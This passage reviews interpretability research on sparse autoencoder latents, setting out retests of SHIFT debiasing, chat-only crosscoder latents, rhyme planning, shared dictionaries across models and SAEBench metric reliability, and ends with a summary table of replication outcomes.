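*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced SHIFT, a method that uses latents to remove an unwanted cue from a classifier. Marks and colleagues tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies, using training texts in which gender perfectly predicted whether someone was a nurse or a professor. A probe trained on these texts was only 63% accurate on biographies where gender and profession were unrelated.

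The researchers applied SHIFT by finding the latents that most influenced the classifier, reading examples to judge which were irrelevant to the profession, and ablating those. Ablating 55 latents raised accuracy to 88.5%, and retraining the classifier afterwards raised it to 93%, as good as a probe trained on balanced data.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* retests this result with two simpler methods. The first uses only the ten of the 55 latents that came from the embedding layer. The model has not yet combined information from different tokens at that layer, so these latents can respond only to individual tokens, such as "she". The second method deletes pronouns and gendered titles from the training texts and trains a new probe.

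| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating all 55 latents | 88.5% | 76% |
| Ablating the 10 embedding latents | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Ablating the other 45 | 84% | 58.5% |
| Deleting gendered words and training a new probe | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from suppressing a few words, which does not require an SAE. The fair comparison for the last row is SHIFT with retraining, at 93%, so the two methods are about equal. Word deletion reached 93.7% with a probe on layer 1, but only 86.5% on layer 4, which the original study used. If test results influenced the choice of layer, the comparison favours word deletion. Even so, the retest supports its main conclusion that this dataset is too easy to show what SHIFT can do.

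The effect itself had already held up with another dictionary. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) applied SHIFT to the same task with an SAE specialised for the subject matter, and reached 90.2% accuracy, or 93.4% after retraining. But it chose the latents automatically from their effect on balanced data, whereas SHIFT's appeal is that it does not need such data. Because the task was the same, the result also does not show that SHIFT works when the cue is harder to remove than a few words.

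Marks accepts that the task was easier than expected and is now less confident that SHIFT will work on harder ones. But Marks still values SHIFT as a way to remove a known cue without labelled examples of it. Deleting words doesn't need labelled examples either, only a list of words, which is easy to write for gender but would be much harder for something like flattery.

### Latents that seemed new in chat models

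Companies train a base model on general text, then train it further to make a chat model. To study what the further training changes, Anthropic researchers introduced the crosscoder, a kind of SAE trained on both models at once. Each latent has a single activation but a separate direction for each model. If its direction in the base model has length zero, the latent seems to exist only in the chat model, and earlier work took such latents to represent concepts that chat training had introduced.

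In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined crosscoder latents for Gemma 2 2B that seemed to exist only in the chat model. Their first crosscoder, which used an L1 penalty as the original work did, had 3,176 such latents, but most did not meet the researchers' criteria for being specific to that model.

They identified two causes, both of which follow from the penalty. It charges each latent in proportion to its activation $f$ times the total length of its two directions. A simplified calculation shows the first problem. Suppose a concept has strength $c$ in one of the models, and training chooses the length $b$ of that model's direction to minimise

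$$f^2(c-b)^2 + \lambda f b, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad b = \max\!\left(0,\ c-\frac{\lambda}{2f}\right).$$

If $\lambda/2f = 0.3$, a concept with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model gets lengths of 0.7 and 0. The latent then looks unique to the chat model even though the base model also has the concept.

The second problem is that the penalty doesn't discourage duplicates. For one shared latent, the penalty is $f$ times the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors, and it is the same for a pair of latents, one for each model. The crosscoder can therefore split a shared concept into a "chat-only" latent and a "base-only" one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs pointing in the same direction.

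To detect both problems, they scaled each latent's chat direction to best fit the base model's activations and compared the result with the fit to the chat model. They also trained a second crosscoder that limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their length, and most of its chat-only latents passed the test.

An intervention supported this. The researchers took the 3,176 latents in each crosscoder that looked most specific to the chat model and split them into a more specific half and a less specific half. They added each half's contributions to the base model's activations, fed the result into the chat model's later layers, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the real chat model's. In the new crosscoder, the more specific half closed 50% of the gap near the start of a reply, and the other half only 6%. In the original type of crosscoder, the more specific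 half did no better than the other.

The claim therefore holds for a smaller set of latents, which detect, for example, false statements by the user and different reasons for refusing a request. The researchers found similar artefacts in Llama 3 chat models and in crosscoders trained by another group. However, the researchers cannot tell whether chat training created a concept or only changed when an existing one becomes active. Held-out text would not have exposed the original error, because the length of a latent's direction does not depend on the text.

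### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance. In a couplet whose second line ends in "rabbit", they found that features for that word were active on the line break before the second line. When they suppressed these features and added one for "green", the ending changed only if they intervened at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

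*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) looked for the same mechanism in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The study used cross-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs but have latents that can write to several later layers, and tested seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. It split the original result into three claims: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the line break, and a plan for the rhyme exists there.

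The first claim held in all seven combinations. In an analysis of 444 pairs of prompts and replacement rhymes, all 247 pairs with a detectable effect also showed it at a single position. But that position was the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes the rhyme, where random directions also had their strongest, though far smaller, effect. The effect was large enough to change the generated text in only two combinations.

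Jacopin found no support for the other two claims in these models. Features for the rhyme were no more common at the line break than elsewhere. In another experiment, the model wrote the whole last line after a word was injected at the line break. With one transcoder, the injected word became the first word in 703 of 720 lines, but the end of the line usually did not rhyme with it. The number of lines that ended in the injected word's rhyme group rose from 21 to 38, but some of those repeated the injected word itself, and without them the difference was no longer significant.

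These tests could have missed a plan carried by features that weren't chosen. Jacopin therefore replaced Gemma 2 2B's entire state at the line break with the state from a nearly identical poem that called for another rhyme. With the replacement, 11 of 1,260 lines ended with the other rhyme, compared with 4 without it, which is not a significant difference.

Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition rather than a refutation. Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably hundreds of times larger than these models. The methods also differed, since Lindsey and colleagues found their features by tracing a particular completion backwards, while Jacopin searched for latents that promote rhyming words. Jacopin also reports that Hanna and Ameisen (2026) reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and found it was stronger in larger ones. The original claim is therefore still plausible for large models.

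The study also shows how much a result can depend on which feature is selected. In one combination, injecting a different feature raised the target word's probability 33,860-fold instead of 3.5-fold. The probability was still only 0.009, so reporting just the ratio would have made a weak effect look dramatic.

### The same concept in four models

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (*SharedSAE*, 2026) trained one dictionary for four language models from different developers, each with roughly a billion parameters. To test whether a latent means the same thing in every model, they wrote a separate label for it from each model's strongest activations, then compared the four labels. For 88 of 90 latents, all four labels named the same concept, and the other two partly agreed.

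Writing the labels separately was a sensible precaution, but the 90 latents are not a random sample. They came from 280 candidates, 250 of which the researchers had chosen partly because many tokens activated them and their activations correlated strongly across the four models. A latent that fires on the same text in every model will get similar labels. Training also made agreement more likely because it required the models to share latents and reconstruct one another's activations.

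The agreement rate was 88 of 90, with a 95% interval of about 92% to 99.7%, but this interval applies only to latents chosen in this way. For 100 latents sampled by firing frequency, only 10.6% of the combinations of label and model reached the researchers' threshold for a clear label. Separate dictionaries for each model did no better, at 4.1% to 10.2%, so the low figure reflects the difficulty of labelling latents more than a fault in the shared dictionary.

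Other tests support a moderate version of the claim. On Wikipedia articles, which the researchers had not used to train the dictionary, the median correlation between models was still 0.72. They also steered each model with 12 labelled latents. At a moderate strength, steering raised the share of generated texts containing the intended concept by 16 to 22 percentage points, while random latents of the same strength changed it by at most 4. Steering with latents that detect single words never worked.

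Models agreed less on the effects of latents than on their labels. For each latent, the researchers listed the 30 tokens that it promoted most in each model. The median overlap between two models was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched latents. The same latent can therefore detect the same concept in two models but affect their outputs differently.

Ognev and colleagues also ran a search that resembles selection by a classifier. They took 13 kinds of concept from earlier research and wrote eight matched pairs of texts for each. A latent qualified only if it responded in the right direction in all four models and its strongest activations on held-out text confirmed the concept. The first condition is weak, since at least one in 16 unrelated latents that fire on the texts would meet it by chance. The held-out check was stricter, and most candidates failed it. The paper presents six latents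 that met both conditions, including one that responds to negative evaluations in two languages.

These six latents also fired in similar contexts in three models that the researchers later connected to the dictionary. The researchers had trained each new model's encoder to select the same latents as the original models, so this agreement is not fully independent evidence.

### Scores that compare dictionaries

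Many papers claim that a new type of SAE finds better features, and support this with benchmark scores that themselves depend on selected latents. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked the main scores in SAEBench. Three of them choose latents with the help of a probe:

- *Sparse probing* measures how well the best few latents predict a label.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) is based on SHIFT. It ablates the latents most associated with an unwanted cue and measures how much bias disappears from a deliberately biased probe.
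- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) ablates the latents that matter most to a probe for one class, and measures how much more this harms that probe than probes for other classes.

Chanin first scored the same dictionary five times with different random seeds. For TPP with 50 latents, the mean score was 0.094, and two single runs had to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. For sparse probing with one latent, the required difference was 0.035 on SAEBench's original five datasets, but only 0.004 on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues.

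A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from known features and compared each score with how accurately the SAE recovered those features. With 10 latents, TPP had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.03). SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with 10 latents but −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 latents, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, both scores also fell as real dictionaries received more training. Chanin advises against using either score.

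Sparse probing did better. For single features, its correlation with accuracy was 0.70 with one latent and 0.76 with four. But with 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, so the test could not separate good dictionaries from mediocre ones.

People most often use these scores to compare small variations of one design. Chanin trained four such variants, each with three seeds. The variants differed by clearly more than the noise on only seven of 34 measures, and four of those seven measured reconstruction rather than feature quality. On several measures, including SCR with 10 latents, a different variant won with each seed, which would happen 37.5% of the time if the winners were random. A claim that one variant finds better features therefore needs evidence from several training runs, even if the benchmark is reliable.

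### The retests together

The table includes the reasoning latents that Ma and colleagues studied.

| Claim | Retest | Outcome | Likely cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE probes are a useful addition to ordinary probes | 113 datasets, with methods chosen on validation data | No average gain | Weak baseline and some chance |
| SAE probes slightly outperform ordinary ones (Anthropic) | Other datasets and better pooling for ordinary probes | Wins on 8.7% of datasets; original dataset not retested | Weak baseline |
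| A latent detects the phrase "living room" | French translations | AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.64 | Dictionary |
| A few latents detect harmful intent more robustly | New sources and new jailbreaks | Worse than an ordinary probe | Dictionary or confound |
| Latents can expose flaws in datasets | Three teams, different datasets | Held, but ordinary probes can find some of the same flaws | None |
| Ablating latents removes gender bias | Another dictionary, and word deletion | Effect held, but word deletion worked as well | Weak baseline |
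| Some latents exist only in the chat model | Scaling test and a different crosscoder | Most of 3,176 failed; a smaller set held | Dictionary |
| A model plans its rhyme at the line break | Four much smaller models | One effective position, but no plan found at the line break | Unclear; perhaps model size or dictionary |
| Shared latents have the same meaning in four models | Separate labels, new text and steering | Held for 88 of 90 selected latents; effects agreed less | None, but the 90 were selected |
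| SCR and TPP measure the quality of a dictionary | Repeated runs and artificial data | Failed | Chance and a flawed measure |
| Latents that separate reasoning from web text detect reasoning | Inserted tokens and counterexamples | None of 248 tested latents qualified | Confound |

Chance appears only twice in the last column, but it may explain more failures than that. Most of these retests changed the baseline, the kind of text or the dictionary. Hardly any tested a published latent again on new texts from the same source, which would show whether it had been selected by chance.

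Counting rows in the table also cannot give a replication rate for all published claims, because researchers tend to retest claims that are prominent, surprising or doubtful. Suppose 800 of 1,000 published claims are sound, and researchers retest 5% of the sound ones and 30% of the others. They would retest 40 sound claims and 60 unsound ones, so only 40% of the retested claims would hold up, although 80% of all claims are sound. The table could instead overstate the rate if researchers mostly test their own claims and publish the tests that succeed.

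The rows are not equivalent, since one concerns a single latent and another more than 3,000. They are not independent either. Neel Nanda co-authored the studies on sparse probing, harmful intent and chat-only latents, so three of the main negative results come from overlapping groups with similar views on what counts as a fair test. Several outcomes could count as success or failure, depending on how broadly one reads the original claim.

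To estimate a replication rate, researchers would have to fix a list of published claims and a criterion for success in advance, draw claims from the list at random, and report every result. They would also need the original dictionary and labelled texts for each claim, which are not always public. For example, Anthropic's biology data and Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder are not public.
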